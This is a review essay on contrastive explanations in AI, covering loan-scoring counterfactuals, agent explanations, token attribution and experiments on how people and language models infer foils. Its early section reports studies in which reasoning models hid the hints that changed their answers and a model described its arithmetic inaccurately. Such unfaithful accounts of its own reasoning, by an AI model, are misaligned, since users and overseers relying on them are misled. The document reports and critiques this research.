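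These disagreements matter in practice for language models, which can give a fluent reason for almost any answer. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) calls an explanation plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and truthful if it fits the facts outside the model. Suppose a model recommends a drug with the explanation that medical guidelines support it. If the guidelines do support it and a doctor finds the reason convincing, but the model chose the drug only because the doctor had already mentioned it, the explanation is truthful and plausible but unfaithful.

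*The Right to Explanation in AI* lists principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One requires that the recipient understand the explanation, and a separate one requires that the explanation accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion.

A language model's explanation can sound like a person's without describing what the model did, because the model learns from text in which people explain how people do things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A child would explain the sum this way, but the researchers had found a different method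 inside the model.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, measured a related failure in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each model got the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint.

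The experiment has a clear foil, the answer that the model gave without the hint. The hint was the only difference between the two prompts, so it explains why the model chose one answer rather than the other, but the written reasoning usually left it out. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer would want to know that it came from a hint, so this doesn't seem to be the ordinary selection people make when they leave causes out of an explanation. The reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so the models weren't just being brief.

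These percentages come from models released in early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. The models also wrote their reasoning while working towards an answer, not in reply to someone who asked why they gave it. The test can only detect reasoning that omits an influence the researchers planted. Reasoning that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else, so some researchers want to check a model's reasoning against the network's inner workings.

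We couldn't detect this failure using Miller's findings, because a short, contrastive answer that suits the listener can be just as unfaithful as a long one. The findings are more useful once we have checked the cause in some other way. In this experiment, "because the prompt said that a professor favoured that option" would have been both faithful and the kind of answer Miller recommends.

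## How AI systems compute an answer to "why this rather than that?"

Suppose a bank uses a program that scores loan applications with the following formula and approves those with at least 9 points:

score = 2 × income (in units of $10,000) − 3 × late payments + years in current job

One applicant earns $40,000, has made one late payment and has been in her job for three years. Her score is 8 − 3 + 3 = 8, so the bank refuses her. If she asks why, she might have any of three comparisons in mind.

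| Her question | The comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | Her own application with different details | She would have got the loan with an income of $45,000, with no late payment or with a fourth year in the job. |
| Why did you refuse me now, when you approved me last year? | Her application last year: $50,000, one late payment, two years, score 9 | Her income fell. |
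| Why did you refuse me, when you approved him? | Another applicant: $40,000, no late payments, two years, score 10 | She made a late payment and he didn't. |

In Van Bouwel and Weber's terms, these are a property contrast, a time contrast and an object contrast. The late payment lowered her score by three points, but it doesn't explain why she did worse than last year, because she had one then too. Her income doesn't explain why she did worse than the other applicant, because they earn the same.

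We can work out these answers by hand because the formula is short. Most AI systems are too complicated for that, so researchers have looked for methods a computer can carry out.

### A definition based on Lipton's difference condition

Miller's paper *Contrastive Explanation* (2021) turns Lipton's difference condition into a formal definition. It uses structural causal models, the sets of equations that Halpern and Pearl used to define explanation.

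Miller separates two kinds of question. "Why P rather than Q?" is about one situation, in which P happened and Q is only hypothetical. "Why P but Q?" is about two situations, and both P and Q really happened. The applicant's first question is of the "rather than" kind and her other two are of the "but" kind. In both cases, the answer is a pair of values for the same variables, such as an income of $40,000 and an income of $50,000. The pair has to meet four conditions:

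- The first value is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
- The second value is at least part of an actual cause of the other outcome, either in a hypothetical situation ("rather than") or in the real comparison case ("but").
- The two sides have no values in common.
- The pair leaves out nothing that would also meet the other conditions.

Miller applies this to the program that labels small animals. If it labels an image "bee" rather than "fly", the answer is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and only two wings. The animal's six legs are also a cause of the label "bee", but the third condition excludes them because a fly has six legs too.

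The definition works less well for the loan. When we compare the applicant with herself last year, it correctly includes her income and excludes the late payment. But it also includes her time in the job, which is now three years and was two last year. Having only three years is a cause of the refusal, since with a fourth she would have been approved. Having two years was a cause of last year's approval, since with one she would have scored 8 and been refused. The difference therefore meets the conditions, even though the extra year helped her. The same problem arises when we compare her with the other applicant.

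Difference closure, the test that Lavelle and colleagues discuss, solves this problem. If we give her last year's income and change nothing else, her score rises to 10 and she gets the loan. If we give her last year's time in the job instead, her score falls to 7. We could also track the points she lost and gained since last year. She lost two for income and gained one for the extra year in the job, so her score is one point lower.

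"Rather than" questions raise a different problem, because the definition doesn't specify how large the difference should be. An income of $45,000 or $450,000 would have got her the loan, and both meet the conditions. This problem doesn't arise in Miller's example, because only one set of features counts as a fly.

Miller also follows Halpern and Pearl in requiring an explanation to tell the listener something new. The applicant presumably knows her own income and payment record. If she also knew the formula, she could work out why the bank refused her, and there would be nothing left to explain. But she probably doesn't know the formula, so a more general version of the definition lets an explanation include part of the model, for example that each late payment subtracts three points.

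This version can also compare two models. If the bank approved an identical application last year, when the pass mark was 8, the difference is in the bank's rule, not in the applicant. Miller wrote that he knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on "but" questions. Yet he cites a study in which doctors using a diagnostic program wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but possibly different diagnoses.

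### Searching for the nearest input with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to choose among the many changes that would have led to a different decision. Their method looks for the smallest one. It leaves the program as it is and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

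Here x is the actual application, f(x′) is the score of the altered one, y′ is the score we want, and d measures the distance between the two applications. λ sets how much it matters to reach the desired score. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough. Because the search can get stuck, the computer runs it from several random starting points, which can also produce several different answers.

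In the loan example, we should treat any score of 9 or more as reaching the target. Otherwise the formula would penalise an application with no late payments because its score of 11 is above 9.

The answer depends heavily on the distance measure. If the measure just adds up the changes, the explanation can depend on the units the bank uses, which nobody would want. If the bank records income in units of $10,000, a raise of $5,000 is a change of 0.5, while removing the late payment or adding a year at her job is a change of 1, so the explanation will be that the applicant needed a higher income. If the bank records income in dollars, the same raise is a change of 5,000, and the explanation will be the late payment or the job instead.

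Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value. Suppose MAD_k is $10,000 for income, one for late payments and four years for time in the job. The three changes then have distances of 0.5, 1 and 0.25, so the nearest alternative is a fourth year in the job.

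The result also depends on whether we add up the changes or their squares. Squaring favours many small changes over one large one. If we use squares, with income in units of $10,000, the nearest application with 9 points has about $1,400 more income, 26 more days in the job and 0.79 late payments. Such an application is impossible because the number of late payments must be a whole number.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with data on American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the answers for a Black student whose predicted grade was below average. In the data, race is 1 for Black and 0 for white.

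| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual values) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared changes | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared changes, race must be 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared changes adjusted for spread, race must be 0 or 1 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Changes divided by MAD, race must be 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The first answer gives the student an impossible value for race, and the second gives her a grade average above the usual American maximum of 4. The last one is the easiest to use because it does not change her grade average. Such measures tend to produce answers that change only a few features, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues prefer them.

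The last three answers also show that the network's prediction depended on the student's race. But race may still matter when an answer doesn't mention it, since each answer describes only some of the features that a decision depends on. The answers for white students left race unchanged, although the network was using it.

This method answers the kind of backward question that Lipton found vague, namely what would have had to be different for the result to change. The distance measure makes the question precise, but we still have to choose it. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several alternatives, since the nearest one may not be the most useful. Someone who can't change her income quickly may prefer to hear about the late payment.

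The method also treats the features as independent, but gaining another year in a job takes a year, and the applicant's income may change in that time. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because a realistic causal model would be hard to build and to explain to the public. They point out that people can use the answers to look for mistakes in their data without such a model. For example, if the bank has wrongly recorded a late payment and the answer includes it, the applicant can check that record.

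Keeping the altered input realistic is harder for photographs. Computers can find tiny changes to an image that make a program label it differently, but the result is usually not quite like any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an alternative has to be possible as well as close, and that their method was not yet reliable for images.

#### Two methods from 2018

Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed looking for "pertinent negatives", which are things whose absence is necessary for the result. The applicant's missing fourth year is an example, because adding it would reverse the decision. This also addresses the many absences problem, since it ignores absences that make no difference to the output. But the late payment is present, so it can't be a pertinent negative, even though she would have got the loan without it.

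Jasper van der Waa and colleagues used "foil trees". In the loan example, we would invent many applicants similar to the real one, run them through the bank's program and train a small decision tree to predict which ones it approves. We would then find the applicant's place in the tree and the nearest place marked "approved", and report where the paths to them differ. The answer might be that her income is below $45,000. But the tree only approximates the program, so it may give the wrong threshold.

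In 2020, Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues extended Wachter's search to return a set of alternatives that differ from one another. For data like the bank's, such a search can do what both older methods do, suggesting the addition of a year as well as the removal of a late payment, and it tests each suggestion on the program itself. *Contrastive Explanation* criticizes the lack of a shared vocabulary among researchers in this area, where "pertinent negatives", "fault lines" and "foils" can all refer to much the same thing. Miller adds that most systems that answer "why not?" questions find an alternative without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil.

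### Agents that choose between actions

The loan program makes a single decision, but a robot or software agent carries out a series of actions, and someone may ask about any of them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for explaining the actions of agents with a "belief-desire-intention" design. The programmer specifies the agent's goals, the ways to achieve each goal and the conditions under which each way is available, which together form a tree.

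In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. The coffee in Ann's office is better, but only available when she is there. Shop coffee is good but expensive. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have used a colleague's card, and it had enough money for the shop, but Ann was out.

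If we ask why the agent fetched its own card, without naming an alternative, the full answer contains six reasons:

- It wanted to get coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If we ask why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, only two of these reasons remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

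Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full list of reasons. The algorithm finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate. It removes any goal that both actions serve, such as getting coffee from the kitchen, and any choice made before that point, such as the choice of the kitchen over the shop. It also removes the conditions that made earlier actions possible. Winikoff bases this last step on Grice's rules of conversation, assuming that someone who asks about a particular action wasn't surprised by anything before it.

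Lipton's difference condition would remove one more reason, that the agent had its own card. Both cards were available, so only the agent's preference explains why it chose its own card over the other. Winikoff's algorithm keeps the card as a reason because having it made the action possible.

The filter still shortens answers a lot. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full answer for each action with the contrastive ones. Once the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same, however long the full answer was.

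When nobody states the foil, the algorithm works out an answer for every valid foil and keeps any reason that appears in at least one answer. A valid foil is an action the agent could have begun with instead, if it had chosen differently at some point in the tree.

This avoids leaving out the reason the person wanted, but it may not shorten the answer at all. In the coffee example, one valid foil is going to the shop. The paths to the shop and the kitchen separate at the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing and the answer still includes all six reasons. One of them is the agent's preference for its own card, which has nothing to do with why it didn't go to the shop.

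This approach takes its reasons from the same tree that the agent uses to choose its actions, so there is little risk of an unfaithful explanation. But it needs such a tree, which a neural network doesn't have by default.

### Correcting the listener's model

Suppose someone asks the coffee agent why it fetched a card rather than going straight to the kitchen. If he doesn't know that getting coffee there requires a card, he needs to learn that, and hearing about the agent's goals and preferences won't help him.

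Researchers in AI planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions in advance, call this approach model reconciliation. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The program has its own model of the task and an estimate of the user's model. It searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make its plan the best one in that model too.

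Suppose the user doesn't know about the card, wrongly thinks Ann is in her office and is mistaken about which floor the kitchen is on. To show that its whole plan was the best, the agent has to tell the user about the card and say that Ann is out. Otherwise the user would expect it to get the better coffee from Ann's office. The agent needn't mention the floor if the user's mistake about it makes no difference to the plan. If the user asks only why the agent didn't go straight to the kitchen, it needn't mention Ann either, so the foil shortens the answer here too.

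An earlier version of *Contrastive Explanation* discusses an abstract case with the same structure, in which an agent performs a preparatory action rather than the main one. If the user knows what the main action requires, he can infer that the requirement wasn't met, and on Miller's definition nothing is left to explain. If he doesn't know the requirement, the explanation is the rule he is missing.

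In model reconciliation, as in the theories of Gärdenfors and of Halpern and Pearl, the explanation depends on what the listener knows. The main difficulty is that the program has to estimate what the user believes. If it estimates wrongly that he knows about the card, it may correct the wrong belief.

### Why a language model chose one word over another

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities, so every choice has tens of thousands of foils. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced methods for finding which parts of the input made a model choose one token over another.

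In an example from Yin and Neubig, the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Older methods score each input word by how much it contributed to "barking", and often give the highest score to the last word, "from". That word explains why the model predicted a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig found that "dog" mattered when they compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" mattered when they compared it with "walking".

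The simplest of their methods erases one input word at a time. Let q(t) be the model's score for the word it chose and q(f) its score for the foil. The contribution of an input word is then

(q(t) with the word − q(t) without it) − (q(f) with the word − q(f) without it)

The table shows how this works with invented scores.

| Input | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Contribution of the erased word |
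|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 5 | 4 | |
| Without "from" | 2 | 1 | (5 − 2) − (4 − 1) = 0 |
| Without "dog" | 3 | 4.5 | (5 − 3) − (4 − 4.5) = 2.5 |

"From" raises both scores by the same amount, so it cancels out. Lewis's account of contrast excludes shared causes in much the same way.

Erasing words is slow for long inputs because the model has to run again for each word. Yin and Neubig's other two methods use gradients, which estimate how the difference between the two scores would change if the input changed slightly. One shows only how much each word matters, while the other also shows which of the two options the word favours.

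Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ by a single word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" rather than "herself". They checked whether each method gave a high score to the word that determines the correct choice. On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, the contrastive methods did better overall than the ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random scores. The improvement was usually larger when the determining word was further from the word the model had to choose.

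This test shows that the contrastive methods pick out the words a linguist would pick. It doesn't directly show that the model relied on those words, since a model might output "themselves" for some other reason. In Herrera's terms, it is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

Yin and Neubig also compared each chosen word with thousands of foils and grouped the foils that had similar explanations. When GPT-2's word was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". This suggests that the model uses similar evidence to rule out all the feminine pronouns, so a single answer might cover a whole contrast class.

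#### The contrast in the input

These methods state the foil for the output but not for the input. Yin and Neubig erase "dog" by replacing the numbers that represent it with zeros, so the result shows why having "dog" rather than a blank favours "barking". If we replaced "dog" with "baby", we would be asking a different question, and "dog" might matter more. The answer, like the question, needs a contrast, as Gijsbers argued for explanations in general.

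*DeltaTrace* (2026) makes the contrast in the input explicit. It compares a model's score for all or part of a response it has already written under two prompts, the original and a version with some words masked. The method then divides the difference between the scores among the masked words, giving each a positive or negative share, so that the shares add up to the whole difference. Similarly, when we compared the loan applicant with herself a year earlier, we divided the change of −1 into −2 for her income and +1 for her extra year. Because the method uses only one response, it doesn't explain why the model wrote that response rather than another.

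#### Choosing the foil

In Yin and Neubig's examples, the researchers chose the foils. Some later methods choose them by rule. For each test question, *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the correct answer with the strongest rival among the model's other options. It fixes both options, then changes something in the model and measures how the gap between their scores changes. If it picked the strongest rival again after each change, the foil might switch from one word to another, and the measurements would no longer be about the same contrast.

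In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models' mistakes by asking why a model wrote a wrong word rather than a correct one. They trace the difference between the two words' scores back through the model, layer by layer, to the input words. They build on work by Arras and colleagues (2025) and others that made this kind of tracing much faster, so they can apply it to prompts of more than 10,000 tokens.

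Tan and colleagues choose the two words as follows:

1. Four language models each suggest the first word at which the response went wrong, and people check the cases where at least two of them agree.
2. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct response when it replaces the wrong word.
3. The wrong word's score must exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means that the model considered it at least 2.7 times as likely.

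In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma rather than "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same family.

For three of the four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, writing code and carrying out tasks as an agent, Tan and colleagues could tell from the contributions of the input words what had gone wrong in most of the cases they analysed. The most common problem was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. They made these judgements by inspecting each case, and it is easy to see a pattern in coloured words once we know the mistake. They got stronger evidence by masking the input words with the largest contributions.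 Masking about two words on average was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong word.

The method was less successful with mathematics. When Qwen3-0.6B had to calculate 1.0175²⁰, which is about 1.41, it wrote "1.4" and then chose 0 rather than 1 as the next digit. A list of influential input words can't explain this, because the mistake was in the calculation. Tan and colleagues think they would have to trace individual neurons to find it.

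They also found a suitable pair of words for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. This is partly because their rules are strict, and a small model may be unable to recover from a mistake even when it gets the right word. But some mistakes also build up over many steps, so there may be no single word that would have corrected them. Tan and colleagues suggest that future methods should compare whole phrases or steps of reasoning instead.

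## Whether the intended contrast can be inferred

A refused loan applicant will probably ask, "Why did you refuse me?" She may be comparing the refusal with her application last year, with somebody else who got a loan, or with the approval she had hoped for. If the bank guesses the wrong comparison, it gives her a true answer to a question she didn't ask. She may not notice, because an answer like "it was your payment record" doesn't show which comparison the bank assumed.

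According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of apps that suggest possible diagnoses, people usually infer an unstated foil from tone of voice and the situation. A program that receives one typed line has no tone of voice to use and often has little information about the situation.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that researchers have focused more on computing the answer than on finding the right foil. Some methods just use the category closest to the one the program assigned. For a photograph labelled "beetle", the foil would be the category the program rates as most similar to a beetle, whether or not the user had it in mind.

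### Contrasts that nobody mentions

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) describes earlier evidence that people explain things relative to unstated contrasts. In a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Chin-Parker and Cantelon, people explained why an item belonged to a category. Their explanations implicitly compared that category with another, which affected how well they learned the categories and applied them elsewhere.

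In *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010) asked participants to explain a sequence of events. Changing the background conditions changed how often participants explained the events by their causes and how often by their purposes. Chin-Parker and Bradner later argued that people infer the contrast class from the context. For example, when we explain why cutting onions makes us cry, we compare it with something similar that doesn't, such as cutting tomatoes. The 2010 result fits this view, but changing the background also changed what participants knew, so they may have explained the events differently because they had different information rather than a different foil in mind.

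In other experiments, researchers supplied the contrast. *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* is about events in which two things play equal parts, such as an ice cube floating in a glass of water. If we have just seen a stone sink in the water, we will probably say that the ice floats because of something about ice. If we have just seen another ice cube sink in pure alcohol, we will probably mention the water instead. In two experiments with events like this, the contrasting situation shifted which thing people named as the cause, and people tended to refer to the contrast in their explanations. The shift was larger when they had to choose one cause than when they gave a rating. People who explained the event by a relation between the two things, such as "ice is less dense than water", tended to treat both as equally responsible.

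### How people choose a foil

These studies show that contrasts affect explanations, but not how a listener works out which contrast somebody else has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg tested three possible clues on 200 American adults. They wrote five short scenarios and made three versions of each, so there were 15 stories in all. In one scenario, Sally opens a window, and the versions differ as follows:

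| Version | Who wants cooler air? | Which works better? | Where is it hotter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sally and Frank | Air conditioning | Inside |
| 2 | Only Frank | Opening the window | Inside |
| 3 | Only Frank | Air conditioning | Outside |

One group of 51 people read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three things the questioner meant: why Sally opened it instead of Frank, why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. They were told to assume that the questioner knew the same facts as they did.

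The other three groups, of about 50 people each, did not see the question. They chose among the three matching events (Frank opens the window, Sally does not open it, Sally turns on the air conditioning), and each group had a different task:

- Prior expectation: say what could happen next, without knowing what Sally did.
- Closeness: say which event is closest to what happened.
- Hindsight expectation: say what could have happened instead.

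The 15 stories had three options each, giving 45 options to compare. The share of people who chose an option as the foil had a correlation of .82 with the share who chose it in hindsight. The correlation was .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation. Hindsight alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the choice of foil, and adding the other two judgements raised this only to 72%. When Besch and Gerstenberg analysed the individual choices, predictions based on prior expectation did worse than treating the three options as equally likely.

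This may seem odd, since people usually ask "why" because something surprised them, and surprise depends on what they expected beforehand. But listeners also learn about the people involved from the outcome. In version 3, before Sally does anything, we might expect her to leave the window alone, because she isn't hot and opening it wouldn't help much. We might also expect somebody to turn on the air conditioning. When we learn that she opened the window, we may conclude that she was hot after all or wanted to do Frank a favour. We then wonder less why she did anything and more why she opened the window when the air conditioning would have worked better.

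This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly because participants chose options without giving their reasons. The result is also less surprising than the correlation suggests, because "What could have happened instead?" is almost a paraphrase of the question about the foil, whose options all contain the word "instead". It would be more informative to know what makes one alternative come to mind in hindsight. Besch and Gerstenberg mention one possibility from earlier research by Kominsky and Phillips, that people prefer to compare what happened with what should have happened. They also suggest that people may favour foils for which they can give a coherent explanation. For example, Sutton may have answered the question of why he robbed banks rather than other targets partly because he had a good answer to it.

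### How much people agree

None of the 15 stories had a real questioner, so the experiment shows which foil people infer but not whether they are right. It does give some idea of how often they would agree. As a benchmark for the language models, Besch and Gerstenberg measured how well one half of the participants predicted the foils chosen by the other half, using cross-entropy, where lower scores are better. The average was 0.86, about what we would get if both halves split 65%, 25% and 10% among the three options. Giving each option equal probability would score ln 3, or about 1.10. If real questioners vary as much as these guesses do, a listener who always picks the most popular foil will often be wrong.

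The conditions were also easier in some ways than those of ordinary life. Participants had only three foils to choose from and could assume that the questioner knew what they knew. A doctor explaining a decision to a patient can't assume this, and the patient's question may be based on a mistake. The conditions were harder in another way, because the questions were written and participants couldn't hear whether "Sally" or "window" was stressed.

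People agree more about another ambiguity, which van Fraassen attributed to the relevance relation. "Why do trees have leaves?" can mean how the leaves got there or what they are for. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, showed 100 American adults 12 questions of this kind and asked what the questioner really wanted to know. Participants chose the question about purpose 86% of the time for animals, such as a dinosaur-like creature with a long tail, and 95% of the time for artefacts, such as a baking tool full of holes. For non-living natural things, such as pointy rocks, they chose the question about how it came about 87% of the time.

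Another 100 people did the task in reverse. They read an explanation and wrote a question that might have led to it, without using the word "why". They tended to write "how" questions for explanations that described causes, and questions about purpose for explanations that described functions. Joo and colleagues also asked a third group which of the two questions they would rather have answered, and for animals and artefacts most people again chose the one about purpose. So listeners may guess well here partly because they assume that others want to know what they would want to know themselves. That assumption works less well for an unusual questioner, such as a biologist who wants to know how the tail grows.

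### How language models choose a foil

Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the same 15 stories and four tasks. They collected 50 answers from each model for every story and task, and let the models output only the letter of the option they chose. The table compares the models with people.

| | Stories in which its most common foil matched people's | Variation in its foils that its own hindsight answers accounted for | Cross-entropy with people's foils (lower is better) |
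|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% | 2.63 |
| People | | 67% | 0.86 |

Choosing at random would match people's most common foil in about five stories, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.2 did much better. But all four had a higher cross-entropy than the 1.10 they would have scored by giving every foil equal probability, so they gave very low probability to foils that many people chose. A chatbot that behaved like this would often pick a sensible foil but assign it far too high a probability.

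The models' expectations also matched their foils less closely than people's did. If a model infers foils as people seem to, the event it names when asked what could have happened instead should usually be the foil it picks for the "why" question. The two were related for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.2, but much more weakly than in people, and they were almost unrelated for Qwen2.5-7B. In the analysis of individual answers, none of the three judgements predicted any model's foils better than treating the possible foils as equally likely.

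The evidence doesn't establish Besch and Gerstenberg's conclusion that the models produce likely sequences of words that overlap with human hindsight without being grounded in it. It shows that a model's answers to two related questions often disagree, and the analysis of individual answers penalises a model heavily for being confident and wrong. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and Besch and Gerstenberg suggest letting models reason in future tests. They knew of no earlier work that compared models with people on this task. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current chatbot would do.

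### What a system can do about a missing foil

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots "why" questions may have to state the foil. This would work, but it relies on users noticing that their question is ambiguous, and the applicant who asks why the bank refused her probably thinks her meaning is obvious.

A system does not always need to infer the contrast. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* argued in 2021 that the morally sensitive tasks people share with AI agents were too complex for an agent to infer the foil from "Why this decision?" But it held that an agent could still give a contrastive explanation if only two decisions were possible, if the contrast was always the same, or if the person had time to state it. Medicine may offer a fixed contrast. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians would like decision-support systems to compare their suggestions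 with existing standards of care, so a system could use the standard treatment as its default foil.

In other cases, the system can ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean compared with last year, or with another applicant?", since only the person asking knows the foil. But clarifying questions take time, which a person supervising an agent in an emergency may not have, and they become annoying if every "why" leads to one. The system could ask fewer of them by first working out the answer for each likely foil and asking only if the answers differ. The applicant's late payment answers her question unless she was thinking of last year, so the bank only needs to find out whether she was.

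A system can also answer for the most likely foil and offer the others as further questions. Suppose that 65% of users have one foil in mind, 25% another and 10% a third. Answering for the first alone serves 65% of users. Answering for the first two serves 90%, but everyone then has to read something irrelevant. Offering the rest as options lets the remaining users find what they wanted, if their foil is listed. This seems the best choice when answers are short and users can easily click on another question.

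The system could also answer for every possible foil, as Winikoff's rule does for agents, but the answer may be long. This works best when one short answer covers several foils. "Ice is less dense than water" helps both someone who has just seen a stone sink in water and someone who has just seen ice sink in alcohol, although the first has to supply the density of stone and the second the density of alcohol.

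The wording of the options matters too. *Explanation Generation* reports an experiment in which people answered "why" questions that compared two words in random order. Their explanations were closer in meaning to the word that came first, and to the more familiar word. If readers of explanations are affected in the same way, a bank that offers an applicant the question "why you and not him?" may direct attention to the applicant's own record, and "why him and not you?" to the other person's.

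Whichever remedy a system uses, it can state the contrast in its answer. Besch and Gerstenberg note that we can usually work out the foil if we know the fact, the cause and what the cause is being compared with. If the answer is "Because your income is $40,000 rather than last year's $50,000", the applicant can see at once that the bank has compared her with herself, and she can say so if she meant the other applicant.

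## Whether contrastive explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can benefit people in one way without benefiting them in others, but experiments often measure one benefit and draw conclusions about another. Suppose a bank's loan officers see a contrastive explanation next to each of a program's recommendations. They might like the explanations. They might understand the program well enough to predict its recommendation for the next applicant. They might make better decisions with its help, for example by noticing when it is wrong. They might also learn something about lending that they could still use if the program broke down.

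### Liking the explanation and trusting the system

Winikoff, whose algorithm uses a foil to shorten an agent's list of reasons, tested the shorter explanations on people he recruited online. They read three scenarios about a search-and-rescue drone and three about a robot that makes pancakes. One group got the full explanation of what the system did, another got a contrastive explanation and a third got none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

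Their preferences depended on the scenario. In the first two pancake scenarios, people tended to prefer the contrastive explanation (a median of 4 on a scale from 1, strongly preferring the full one, to 5). In the third pancake scenario and the first drone scenario, they tended to prefer the full explanation (a median of 2). They had no significant preference in the last two scenarios. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how they rated the quality or level of detail of their explanations.

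A badly chosen foil may account for one of these results. In the third scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with throwing the pancake into the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped it then, rather than later, would have found the full explanation more useful.

The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the group with full explanations did. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). But people who got no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation changed trust significantly compared with none. (Winikoff swaps the two medians for full explanations in one passage, but both are below the no-explanation medians either way.) So the contrastive explanations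 may only have avoided the harm that the full ones did. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people with none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

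The other evidence for contrastive explanations is weaker. Contrastive explanations made people more confident than full explanations did that the system had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and more inclined to think they understood it in one. If contrastive explanations had no effect on perceived understanding, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses. He excluded 27 people because their short and long answers about trust didn't match, and excluding people based on the outcome itself could have affected the comparison between groups.

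More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff's systems did, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also help people distrust a system that made mistakes.

Experts' opinions are favourable too, though the evidence is limited. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which four experienced ship's officers reviewed a program that steers a ship away from collisions. In each of four simulated encounters, the program compared its proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative. For each comparison, it named the objective on which the proposal improved most, such as the distance to another ship. The officers generally rated these explanations as useful for understanding and supervising the program. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept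 or reject a manoeuvre, and their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the simplest encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

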